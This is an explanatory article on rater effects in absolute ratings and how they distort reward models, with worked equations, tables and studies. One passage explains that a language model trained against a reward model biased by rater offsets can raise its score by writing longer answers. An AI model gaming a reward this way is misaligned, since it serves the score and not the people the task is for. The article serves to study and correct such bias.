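# Rater effects and response styles in absolute ratings, and how to correct for them

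## Why can the same response get a 4 from one rater and a 7 from another?

Rater effects are patterns in scores that come from the raters rather than the work being scored. Examiners have long known that a student's essay grade can depend on who reads it. Eckes (2017) argues in *Rater effects* that raters actively construct a judgment from their experience, their expectations and their own interpretation of the scale's categories, so some of the variation in scores comes from the raters. Survey researchers study a related pattern called a response style, which is a habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question's content.

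An absolute rating is a number or category that a rater gives to one response on a fixed scale, without choosing a preferred response from several. The response may be a model's answer, a summary or an essay, and the rater may be a person or another model. Developers of language models now collect these ratings in bulk.

Rating scales differ between studies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that one score would not anchor the next. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*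 (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores from 15 raters who had judged news summaries for OpenAI on a scale from 1 to 7.

The usual alternative is to show a rater two responses and ask which is better. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings partly because they record how strong a preference is, and because you can derive a ranking from ratings but not the reverse. They acknowledged that using a slider takes more effort than making a choice, which makes each person's ratings noisier, and that scores are less comparable between people than choices are.

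### What a reward model does with the number

Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score responses, then use its scores to train another model. Wang and colleagues added a final layer to a large language model so that it output five numbers, one per criterion, then trained the whole network to reduce the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. In one experiment, they combined three of the five predictions into a single reward and used reinforcement learning to make a second language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

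As Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS*, the standard recipe for training a reward model pools everyone's judgments and drops the label that records who gave each one. If one person's 4 means the same as another person's 7, the reward model cannot detect this.

### Taste, scale and noise

Two raters may give the same response a 4 and a 7 because they disagree about what makes a response good. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can follow the same instructions faithfully and still score a blunt but accurate answer very differently.

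Raters may also agree completely about the response but use the scale differently. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same responses, and leniency is the tendency to give higher ones. Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that two AI models of identical quality can end up with different ratings because one was scored by a harsher rater. Language models used as graders also differ in severity, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

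The gap may also be noise, and the same rater would have given a different number on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in the PRISM data. One participant rated an exchange in which the user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

How a developer should handle a gap between raters' scores depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the gap alone. Wang and colleagues added two annotators whenever the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, kept the three scores in closest agreement, and then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where those scores still differed by more than 2. They acknowledged that such differences can be honest differences of opinion. A rule like this also can't distinguish a careless annotator from a strict one who ranks every response correctly.

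Repeated ratings help with part of the problem. If a rater sees the same response twice and gives it 30 and then 80, taste and scale habits probably don't explain the gap, since neither is likely to have changed much in between. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeated ratings cannot expose a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative", because that rater will look perfectly reliable. To separate taste from scale use, one has to check whether raters put several responses in the same order.

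### A line for each rater

The simplest model of scale use gives every rater a straight line:

y_ij = a_j q_i + b_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is the score rater j gives response i, and q_i is the response's quality, assumed to be the same for all raters. The offset b_j shifts all of the rater's scores up or down, the slope a_j determines how much they change with quality, and e_ij is the remaining error.

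Take four responses of rising quality, R1 to R4, and three raters with a scale from 1 to 7.

| Response | Quality q | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| R2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| R3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| R4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

No rater reverses the order, yet A gives R4 a 7 and B gives it a 4. A and B have the same slope, 1, and differ only in offset, which is 3 for A and 0 for B. Rater C shows central tendency, with a best-fitting line that has a slope of 0.6 and an offset of 2.5. Rounding that line to whole numbers gives C's exact scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5, with R2 and R3 tied. C scores R1 two points higher than B does but R4 only one point higher, so no single correction for leniency would make C's scores match B's.

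If every rater scores every response, the averages still put the responses in the right order. When raters score different responses, the order can be wrong. For example, if A scores R2 and B scores R4, the weaker response gets a 5 and the stronger one gets a 4.

The scale in the quality column is a convention. If it ran from 4 to 7, A's offset would be 0 and B's would be −3, but the scores in the table would be the same. The scores are informative only about differences between raters. Low scores from a single rater can't show that the rater is severe, so Eckes defines severity by comparison with either a group of other raters or benchmark scores.

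An offset and a positive slope never change how a rater ranks responses. Raj fitted a line of this kind for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, using a reward model's prediction as a proxy for quality. After pulling the noisy estimates toward the average, Raj found only one negative slope. Yet the reward model's scores agreed with the participants' rankings in only about 68% of pairs. Offsets and positive slopes can't explain the disagreement in the other 32%, so it must come from taste, noise, or errors in the reward model.

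The equation has no term for taste. If someone genuinely prefers R1 to R4, contrary to the table, that preference is counted as error in e_ij, along with lapses of attention. The convenient assumption that this error averages out to zero may also be wrong. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters were also more permissive, giving scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half.

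Real raters don't have to follow straight lines either. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes two hypothetical reviewers who score from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9. A line through those two points would pass 1 before the first reviewer's score reached 0.32. Even in the table, A has no room left on the scale for a response better than R4. The straight line is a first approximation, useful mainly because it makes clear what happens next.

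### How scale use becomes false reward

Let x be what the reward model reads, a prompt together with a response, and let r(x) be the score it predicts. Training on squared error pushes r(x) toward the average rating that x would receive, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values. Put the rater's line into that average. The error drops out if its mean is zero, quality depends only on x, and what remains is

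r(x) = q(x) E[a|x] + E[b|x]

The two expectations are the average slope and average offset of the raters who score x. The key question is whether these averages vary with x.

If the developer assigns raters at random, every response gets the same mix of strict and lenient raters, and the prediction is quality times one constant, plus another constant. With A, B and C equally likely, the prediction runs from 2.7 for R1 to 5.3 for R4. It describes an average rater who matches none of the actual ones, which is Raj's complaint about pooled models generally, but the order is right and the steps are even. The raters' offsets then act as extra noise, so the developer needs more ratings to reach the same precision. In a small sample, some responses may still happen to get stricter raters than others.

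Now suppose that short and long responses are equally good and that a typical rater would give both a 4. A severe team, one point below typical, scores the short responses and gives them a mean of 3. A lenient team, one point above, scores the long ones and gives them a mean of 5. Quality is the same on both sides, so the difference in predicted reward is just the difference in offsets:

r(long) − r(short) = (+1) − (−1) = 2

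The reward model has learned to score longer responses two points higher, even though no rater gives extra points for length. A language model trained against it can raise its score by writing more. Collecting more ratings under the same arrangement only makes the estimate of this false length effect more precise.

Even a partial split can bias the scores. If the lenient team scores three quarters of the long responses and one quarter of the short ones, and the severe team scores the rest, the average offset is +0.5 for long responses and −0.5 for short ones, so long responses still get a one-point advantage. Differences in slope can also bias rewards. If raters like C score all the poetry and raters like B score all the code, a one-step improvement raises the reward by 0.6 points for a poem and 1 point for a program.

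Subtracting each team's mean from its scores would remove the premium in this example, but only because we assumed the responses are equally good. Scores alone can't distinguish a severe team from one that received worse responses. To tell the two apart, we need both teams to rate some of the same responses.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a real case in which the raters changed over time. A company had reviewers score 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of each later batch. The colleague's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches, so this change alone would lower a batch average by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The raw trend flattened, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang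 and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

They could make that adjustment because the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches. It also assumes that neither reviewer got the harder recordings within a batch and that neither grew stricter or milder over time. This is a preliminary working paper about three reviewers at one firm, so the effect sizes may not hold elsewhere, though the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual conditions.

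### Offsets that cancel

An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the choice between answers to that prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for paired choices, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so an amount added to both cancels out. The paper also shows that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal language model under the usual training objective, which maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model.

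So it helps if one person scores all the responses to a prompt. Rater A gives R1 and R2 a 4 and a 5, and rater B gives them a 1 and a 2, but both put R2 one point above R1. Wang and colleagues had their annotators score the two responses to each prompt one after the other because they found that this led to better calibrated scores. Differences in slope do not cancel, however. C's scores for R1 and R4 are two points apart, while A's and B's are three points apart, and C gives R2 and R3 the same score, which yields no preference. When Wang and colleagues converted their ratings into preferred and rejected pairs, they had to discard the ties, which left 7,221 pairs out of roughly 10,100. Some of those ties were presumably between responses that were equally good.

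The length premium therefore depends on how the answers are divided between the two teams. If different teams score the short and long answers to the same question, the scores include the full premium. If one team scores every answer to a given question, the offset is the same for all of them and cancels when the reward model compares any two.

That is the ideal case, but two problems can arise. First, the two prompts may have gone to raters with different offsets. Wang and colleagues say that training on absolute ratings has an advantage over Bradley–Terry rewards because a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another, but different offsets remove this advantage. Second, a reward model has to generalise to text it has not seen. If the lenient team received the questions that call for long answers, question type and answer length coincide in the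 training data. A model that attributes the two extra points to length then fits the ratings as well as one that attributes them to question type, but given a short and a long answer to a new question, it will score the long one higher.

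## How common and how large are severity, leniency and central tendency?

The damage that different offsets and slopes do to a reward model depends on how much real raters differ. Psychologists have studied these differences for about a century, mostly in employers' ratings of staff and examiners' marks for essays. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the main terms to the 1920s and 1930s. Thorndike described halo in 1920, when he noticed that one overall impression affected raters' scores on separate criteria. In 1922 Kingsbury added high-low raters and a fear of making distinctions. Kneeland seems to have coined "lenient" in 1929 for raters whose averages sat well above the middle of the scale, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) covers severity, central tendency and halo,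 and adds two more effects, randomness and a severity that changes with what the rater is scoring.

### What each effect looks like in the scores

Severity and leniency shift a rater's mean. On the four responses in the earlier table, rater A averages 5.5, rater C 4 and rater B 2.5. Central tendency narrows the spread of a rater's scores around the midpoint. C's scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 1.1 for A and B.

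Saal and colleagues separate central tendency from range restriction, which is a narrow spread of ratings anywhere on the scale. A rater who gives 6, 6, 7 and 7 has a restricted range but no central tendency. Extreme responding is overuse of the ends of the scale.

| Effect | Pattern | Simple statistic | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Scores lower or higher than other raters' | Difference between raters' means | The rater got worse or better responses |
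| Central tendency | Scores cluster at the midpoint | Small standard deviation, mean near the midpoint | The responses were middling |
| Range restriction | Scores cluster at any one point | Small standard deviation, wherever the mean is | The responses were about equally good |
| Extreme responding | Scores pile up at the ends | Large share of scores in the lowest and highest categories | The responses were very good or very bad |

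The mean rating alone can't establish central tendency, although some researchers have used it to do so. A rater who gives 1, 1, 7 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 averages 4, the midpoint.

A rater who compresses the scale and a rater who saw only middling work can produce the same scores, so even the mean and the spread together can't distinguish them. Rater B's scores equal the quality of the responses, so B would give four responses with qualities of 3, 4, 4 and 5 scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5. Rater C gave those same scores to a much more varied set.

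Measures of severity have a similar problem. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the mid-1970s and found that researchers usually measured leniency by comparing the average score with the scale's midpoint. This assumes that the average person being rated belongs at the midpoint. But employers try to hire good people, and weight lifters, to use Saal and colleagues' example, should score above the midpoint on strength. The method can also miss severity, because if half the raters are harsh and half are lenient, the overall average may land on the midpoint. Comparing raters who scored the same responses avoids both mistakes, though it can't show whether the whole group is too generous.

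### How far apart raters are

Some of the most detailed measurements come from TestDaF, a German language test for foreign students applying to German universities. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes (2005) analysed the scores from April 2002, when 1,359 candidates took the writing section. The 29 essay raters were experienced teachers and specialists who had all been trained, licensed and monitored. Two raters independently scored each essay on three criteria, using a four-category scale.

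Eckes estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which places raters and candidates on one log-odds scale, measured in logits. The harshest and most lenient essay raters were 4.26 logits apart, so a candidate's odds of getting the higher of two adjacent categories rather than the lower were about 70 times better with the most lenient rater than with the harshest. The candidates' proficiency covered a range about three times as wide as that gap. In the speaking section, the 31 raters' severity spanned 2.85 logits, a little over a fifth of the candidates' range.

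These gaps affected the levels candidates received. The harshest rater and another fairly strict one gave one candidate's essay an average of 4.33, which earned the second-highest level. After adjustment for the raters, the average was 4.65, enough for the highest. Another candidate had two very lenient raters and reached the highest level with 4.50, but the adjusted score was only 4.03. Across all candidates, adjustment would have changed the awarded level for 13.5% in writing and 17.1% in speaking. The adjusted levels could also be wrong, since the estimates of writing proficiency had an average standard error of 0.83 logits.

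The raters were still fairly consistent with themselves. By the usual tolerances, none of the essay raters was erratic, though about a quarter gave scores that varied less than the model predicted, which could indicate central tendency or halo. Their severity varied more across criteria than across candidates. Scores departed clearly from what the rater's overall severity would predict in 38% of rater-criterion pairings, compared with about 4% of rater-candidate pairings. A single offset per rater therefore summarizes these raters' treatment of different candidates reasonably well, but is less accurate for different criteria.

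The evidence for central tendency is weaker. *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition with a Many-Faceted Rasch Model* (Engelhard, 1994) studied 264 compositions and 15 raters. About 80% of the ratings fell in the two middle categories, which Engelhard took as a sign of central tendency. But careful raters could produce the same figure. If writing ability follows a bell curve and the outer categories begin about 1.3 standard deviations from the average, 80% of compositions belong in those two categories.

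The largest estimates of rater effects come from job ratings. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, used two data sets with more than 2,000 managers each. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. Raters' idiosyncrasies accounted for 62% of the variance in one data set and 53% in the other, while the manager's performance accounted for 21% and 25%. Random error made up 11% and 18%.

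The 62% includes more than severity. Idiosyncratic variance is whatever one rater's scores for a manager have in common with each other but not with other raters' scores, so it also includes halo and anything true that one colleague noticed and the others missed. Severity is also only part of the figure in Hoyt and Kerns's (1999) meta-analysis of 79 studies, which Eckes cites. They attributed an average of 37% of the variance in ratings to raters' severity combined with their different reactions to particular people. The figure rose to 49% for ratings that required inference, such as global ratings of achievement.

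There is less data on people who rate the output of language models, and it rarely separates severity from other differences between raters. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people rated the bias in models' answers on a 5-point scale. For the 259 questions with more than one rater, the standard deviation between raters averaged 0.8 points. That figure reflects taste and noise as well as severity, and the raters worked from summaries of the answers, which may have obscured differences in tone. Zhang and Esposito's study of interview reviewers is a rare commercial example that estimates severity separately, but the estimate compares only two people.

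### Why correlations miss severity

Researchers often report the correlation between raters as evidence of agreement. For raters j and k who both scored n responses, it is

r = Σ_i (y_ij − m_j)(y_ik − m_k) / (n s_j s_k)

where m_j and m_k are the two raters' means and s_j and s_k are their standard deviations. Subtracting each rater's mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviations removes the slope. Raters A and B are three points apart on every response, yet their correlation is a perfect 1. Even A and C correlate at 0.95, and the small shortfall comes only from C's rounding.

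In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 creative proposals from teams. The raters' mean scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they agreed moderately about which teams did better. But Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that counts differences between raters' means as disagreement, was close to zero.

Which statistic matters depends on how the scores will be used. All four raters in *Too Late to Prune* scored every submission, so their differences in severity didn't affect the comparison between teams, but they would have if only one of them had scored each submission. A developer who divides responses among annotators should therefore check the annotators' means on shared responses as well as their correlations. Removing severity would still leave considerable disagreement among the four raters, since their correlations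 were only 0.35 to 0.55.

### Where the differences come from

Differences in expertise may explain some differences in severity. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Their agreement with the experts was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's two explanations are that the crowd workers had no training in the theories behind the criteria, and that they paid more attention to what a speaker seemed to intend than to what the speaker expressed. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent leniency reflects a different idea of empathy. Subtracting a constant from the crowd workers' scores would bring the averages together without resolving that disagreement. Experienced raters can also differ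 in severity, as the TestDaF teachers did.

The wording of the scale can also move the average. Saal and colleagues point out that if a scale has four negative labels and only one positive label, its psychological midpoint isn't its numerical midpoint. Someone with a neutral opinion has to choose a point near the top and may look lenient. More detailed labels don't necessarily help. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them. Leniency appeared whether or not the scale described typical behaviour at points along it. With only three professors, though, it is hard to rule out that the high ratings were deserved.

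The number of categories limits which effects can occur. With two categories, there is no middle to overuse, and a severe rater can only give fewer positive scores. With seven categories, a rater can be harsh by one point or by three, and can be harsh about good responses but not bad ones.

A rater's motives are hard to infer from scores. Saal and colleagues quote a description of central tendency as an unwillingness to go out on a limb, but a rater may also choose the middle because they are unsure or the work is average. A manager who has to deliver a bad appraisal in person has a reason to be generous that someone rating anonymous model answers lacks, which is one reason to be careful about applying workplace figures to annotators.

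Severity may not be a stable trait. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 146 college students watch videotapes of people performing two jobs. Students who were severe about one person tended to be severe about others in the same job, but their severity didn't carry over to the second job. Restriction of range was more consistent across the two jobs. An offset estimated from an annotator's ratings of summaries might therefore be wrong for the same annotator's ratings of code.

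### Are unusual scores inaccurate scores?

Psychologists traditionally called these patterns rating errors and assumed that raters who showed less of them were more accurate. Checking this requires a standard from outside the group of raters. Borman, for example, first asked 14 experts to score the videotapes carefully and used their average as the true score. The experts agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, though their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

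In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), Murphy and Balzer combined 10 studies with 1,096 participants and compared measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05. Even at the 90th percentile, the correlations averaged only 0.11 after statistical corrections. Murphy and Balzer advised against using error measures as indirect indicators of accuracy.

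Part of the trouble may be that different error measures can give conflicting results. Saal and colleagues report a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two types of scale. One type looked better when the researchers measured leniency by the differences between raters, but the other looked better when they used the skewness of the scores (how lopsided the distribution was).

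These findings are compatible with the TestDaF results. A developer can use a rater's severity to decide how far to move the rater's scores, but the kind of accuracy that matters most for ranking is the ability to tell better responses from worse ones. Rater B is severe and still puts all four responses in the right order. A rater who gives R1 to R4 scores of 5, 3, 5 and 3 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which would look unremarkable next to A, B and C, but this rater scores the worst response two points above the best.

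A screen that removes annotators with unusual means or spreads would discard B and keep the rater who got the order wrong. It would also make the remaining scores more uniform, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in quality. Selecting annotators for high agreement isn't a safe substitute, because raters can share a bias. A better test is to give every annotator some of the same anchor responses, whose quality experts have agreed on in advance, and check whether the annotator's scores put them in the right order. Those scores can also be used to estimate the annotator's offset and slope.

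Score distributions can still help a developer decide which annotators to check first. An annotator who has given 200 responses a 4 may not be reading them, or may have received 200 similar responses. The developer could find out by having the annotator rate a few anchor responses of obviously different quality.

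## Does a score depend on what the rater saw just before?

Severity and central tendency describe how a rater scores in general, but a rater can also give the same response different scores depending on the responses around it. Suppose a rater who would normally give a summary a 4 out of 7 has just given an excellent one a 7. In a contrast effect, the excellent summary makes the next one look worse, so the rater gives it a 3. In an assimilation effect, which psychologists also call anchoring, the rater starts from the 7 and doesn't move far enough from it, so the next summary gets a 5.

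A range effect builds up over the whole session. The best and worst summaries a rater has seen come to define 7 and 1, so a middling summary scores higher in a poor set than in a good one. Shuffling the responses does little to change this, because a range effect depends mainly on which responses are in the set. Shuffling does change which responses are affected by contrast and assimilation, since those depend on the response rated just before.

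### Range-frequency theory

In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, the psychologist Allen Parducci describes a rating as a compromise between two quantities:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the response's position in the range, which is its distance above the worst response divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its rank, calculated here as the fraction of the other responses that are worse. The weight w and J both lie between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score is 1 + 6J.

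Take a response with a quality of 50 and put it in three different sets, with w at 0.5.

| Qualities in the set | R | F | J | Score from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: 10, 20, 30, **50**, 60 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 5.65 |
| Strong: 40, **50**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 2.35 |
| Same ends as the weak set: 10, **50**, 54, 57, 60 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 4.15 |

The same response scores about 6 among weak responses and 2 among strong ones. In the third set, the worst and best responses are as good as those in the weak set, but the response still scores 1.5 points lower because most of the others are better than it.

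Parducci tested the theory in 1968 by having people win small sums of money and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with larger sums more common. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, with smaller sums more common. Both groups won 14 cents on average, yet the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4.

In the formula, the average of F is always one half, so a group's mean rating depends only on where its average win falls between its lowest and highest wins. The average win of fourteen cents is above the middle of the first group's range and below the middle of the second's. With w at 0.5, the formula predicts a mean rating of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second.

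Anyone who compared only the means would conclude that the second group was more severe by about a point. Having both groups rate a few of the same items wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the other items would still affect those ratings. Parducci tabulates ten comparisons, covering squares of different sizes, sweet drinks and other stimuli. The rating of an item near the middle of the range changed with the context by between 0.11 and 0.42 of the scale, or roughly 0.7 to 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

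These are mostly laboratory judgments of simple things. An experienced essay reader brings a standard from outside the session, so the effect may be much smaller. Psychologists also disagree about how much rank matters in ordinary life. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* cautions against giving much weight to studies that found no significant effect of rank, because their designs were too weak to detect one.

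### Carry-over from one response to the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for contrast and assimilation in the work of paid online annotators. They fitted this equation:

y_t = β0 + β1 y_(t−1) + β2 g_t + error

Here y_t is the score a worker gives the current item, y_(t−1) is the score the same worker gave the previous item, and g_t is an expert's score for the current item. If only the current item matters, β1 is zero. A negative β1 suggests contrast and a positive one suggests assimilation.

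In two true-or-false tasks, β1 was negative. When workers judged which of two events came first, those with at least 60% accuracy had 43% lower odds of answering "true" after a "true" than after a "false". When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were 16% lower. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which a worker who expects a balanced mix of answers feels that a "false" is due after a "true".

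The opposite happened when workers rated translations on a 100-point slider, the task closest to rating a language model's answers. Their scores moved towards the previous score. At least 15 workers scored each set of 100 sentences, and Mathur and colleagues standardised each worker's scores. For reliable workers, the coefficient on the previous score (β1) was 0.030, so a previous score two standard deviations higher raised the next by only 0.06 standard deviations. For workers who had failed the quality checks, β1 was 0.192. Reliable workers' β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still learning to use the slider at the start.

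In a second comparison, sentences that followed a high-scoring sentence scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. This is a larger effect than the slope of 0.03, which would produce a gap of about 0.07 if the scores follow a bell curve. The 0.18 may be too high because the comparison didn't adjust for the quality of the current sentence, and better sentences may have happened to follow high-scoring ones. The slope may be too low because the workers all saw the sentences in the same order, and Mathur and colleagues used the workers' average in place of an expert's score. Any carry-over the workers shared is already in that average, so the regression can't detect it. Even 0.18 is well below the 0.79 standard deviations that separated the two interview reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study.

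A coefficient near zero wouldn't rule out sequence effects, since contrast and assimilation can cancel each other out. Mathur and colleagues found no significant carry-over in a separate dataset among workers who agreed reasonably well with experts. Workers rated headlines for six emotions and overall positivity, so each gave six other ratings between one anger rating and the next, which may have weakened any effect.

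More recent evidence from annotation projects is mostly less detailed. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* reports that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed a contrast effect, in which texts seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones in a row. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses why annotators disagree about offensive language and lists item order among the influences it leaves out.

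Language models can also carry information over from one response to the next if they score several in one conversation. According to *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a model's earlier answers influence its later ones in ways that vary between models and system prompts. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that showing a model feedback from a previous judge raised its scores in every configuration. Unlike with human raters, a developer can avoid both influences by starting a new conversation for each response and leaving out earlier verdicts.

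### When bad responses become rare

A rater's standard can also move when the mix of responses changes during the work. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the spectrum fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 351st dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change.

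The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

In another study, participants reviewed 240 research proposals and decided which to allow. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The frequency term in Parducci's formula can account for this. Some very unethical proposals still appeared, so the ends of the range stayed roughly the same, but an ambiguous proposal now ranked among the worst in the set.

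The same could happen to annotators who flag harmful answers as a model becomes safer. They might start flagging milder answers, and the developer would underestimate the improvement. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that studies of visual search usually find the opposite: when targets are rare, people miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Looking for one dangerous sentence in a long answer may be more like visual search than like sorting dots, so it is hard to predict which way an annotator's standard will move.

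### Early and late in a sequence

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that contestants who performed later scored higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (2017) describes earlier research on Eurovision and on a classical music competition in which later performers generally scored higher even though a random draw set the order. The random draw matters because organisers could otherwise produce this pattern by putting the strongest acts last, even if raters were unbiased.

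*Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) suggests that judges avoid extreme scores until they have worked out how to use the scale. A judge who gives the first singer top marks cannot give a better one a higher score later. On this account, early scores are too low for good performances and too high for bad ones. A rater's scores would therefore show central tendency that fades with practice, and a straight line fitted to all of them would have too low a slope for the later ones. In a contest where most performers are good, the average score would also rise over time.

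In one study of oral examinations, waiting until the end to give any scores stopped examiners from avoiding extreme scores for early candidates. But Bruine de Bruin found that later Eurovision contestants scored higher whether judges gave their marks after each song or at the end. She proposes that judges form an impression of each contestant as they go, even if they write down the marks later.

### Responses shown together

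If a rater sees several responses to one prompt on the same screen, each response is part of the context for the others. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* (Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a film review titled "Average In The Extreme". The review doesn't look positive by itself, but it does next to one titled "Stack of Lies".

In one model of workers who flagged inappropriate comments on LinkedIn posts in batches of five, a worker has probability λ of judging each comment in a batch independently. Otherwise, the worker ranks the five comments and flags the worst few, how many depending on the number of bad comments the worker expects. The best-fitting λ was 0.79, which would mean that workers judged about a fifth of batches by comparison. According to the model, they flagged no comments in more than 60% of those batches. A worker who clicks through without reading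 would also flag nothing, so some of that fifth may be due to carelessness.

Zhuang and colleagues then used the model to correct the labels. A majority vote found fewer than 80% of the comments that experts considered inappropriate, and the corrected labels found 87%. Choosing a better cut-off for the vote achieved most of that gain without the model, raising the figure to about 85%. The researchers describe how to extend the method to numerical ratings but didn't test the extension.

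A similar mixture shows how seeing two answers side by side affects their absolute ratings. Suppose four fifths of each score comes from the answer's own quality, from 0 to 100, and one fifth comes from its place in the pair, with 100 for the better answer and 0 for the worse. For a hard prompt, answers with qualities of 20 and 30 would score 16 and 44. For an easy prompt, answers with qualities of 70 and 80 would score 56 and 84. The gap within each pair grows from 10 points to 28, while the gap between the better answer to the hard prompt and the worse answer to the easy one shrinks from 40 to 12.

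Showing answers together therefore suits a developer who only wants to know which answer to a prompt is better, and each rater's offset cancels out of the comparison. But the scores are no longer fully absolute, so a reward model trained on them would partly learn how each answer compared with its neighbour, which isn't in the reward model's input. If one model's answers always appear next to those of a much weaker model, they will score higher than they would have alone.

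### Which remedies work

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| One random order for all raters | Averages over many responses, such as a model's overall score | Carry-over in the score of each response |
| A separate random order for each rater | Carry-over that raters would otherwise share | Extra noise, and the effect of the overall mix |
| Practice items from both ends of the range | Early avoidance of extreme scores | Carry-over, and the effect of rank within the set |
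| The previous score in the statistical model | Average carry-over | Range effects, and differences between raters in how much carries over |

Crowdsourcing projects have often shuffled the items once and given every worker the same order. Averaging over more workers then doesn't remove the bias, because the same sentence precedes a given translation for all of them. When Mathur and colleagues averaged 15 workers' scores, the gap between translations that followed good and bad sentences was still 0.12 standard deviations. They recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that carry-over is independent between workers and averaging reduces it. But workers will then disagree more, as the Estonian dataset's creators suspect theirs did. With only one rating per response, averaging isn't possible and the full error remains.

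In paired comparisons, a common way to balance the order is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels a preference for the first position, but *OSCAR* (2026) shows mathematically that the judge will still look less sensitive to quality than it is. Let the log-odds of preferring a response be γx + β when it comes first and γx − β when it comes second, where x is its advantage in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity and β is the position bias. If β is 1 and the two responses are almost equally good, a small improvement changes the averaged preference by only 79% as much as it would without the bias. This happens because position decides some of the close comparisons, and averaging turns those into ties instead of recovering what the judge would have preferred.

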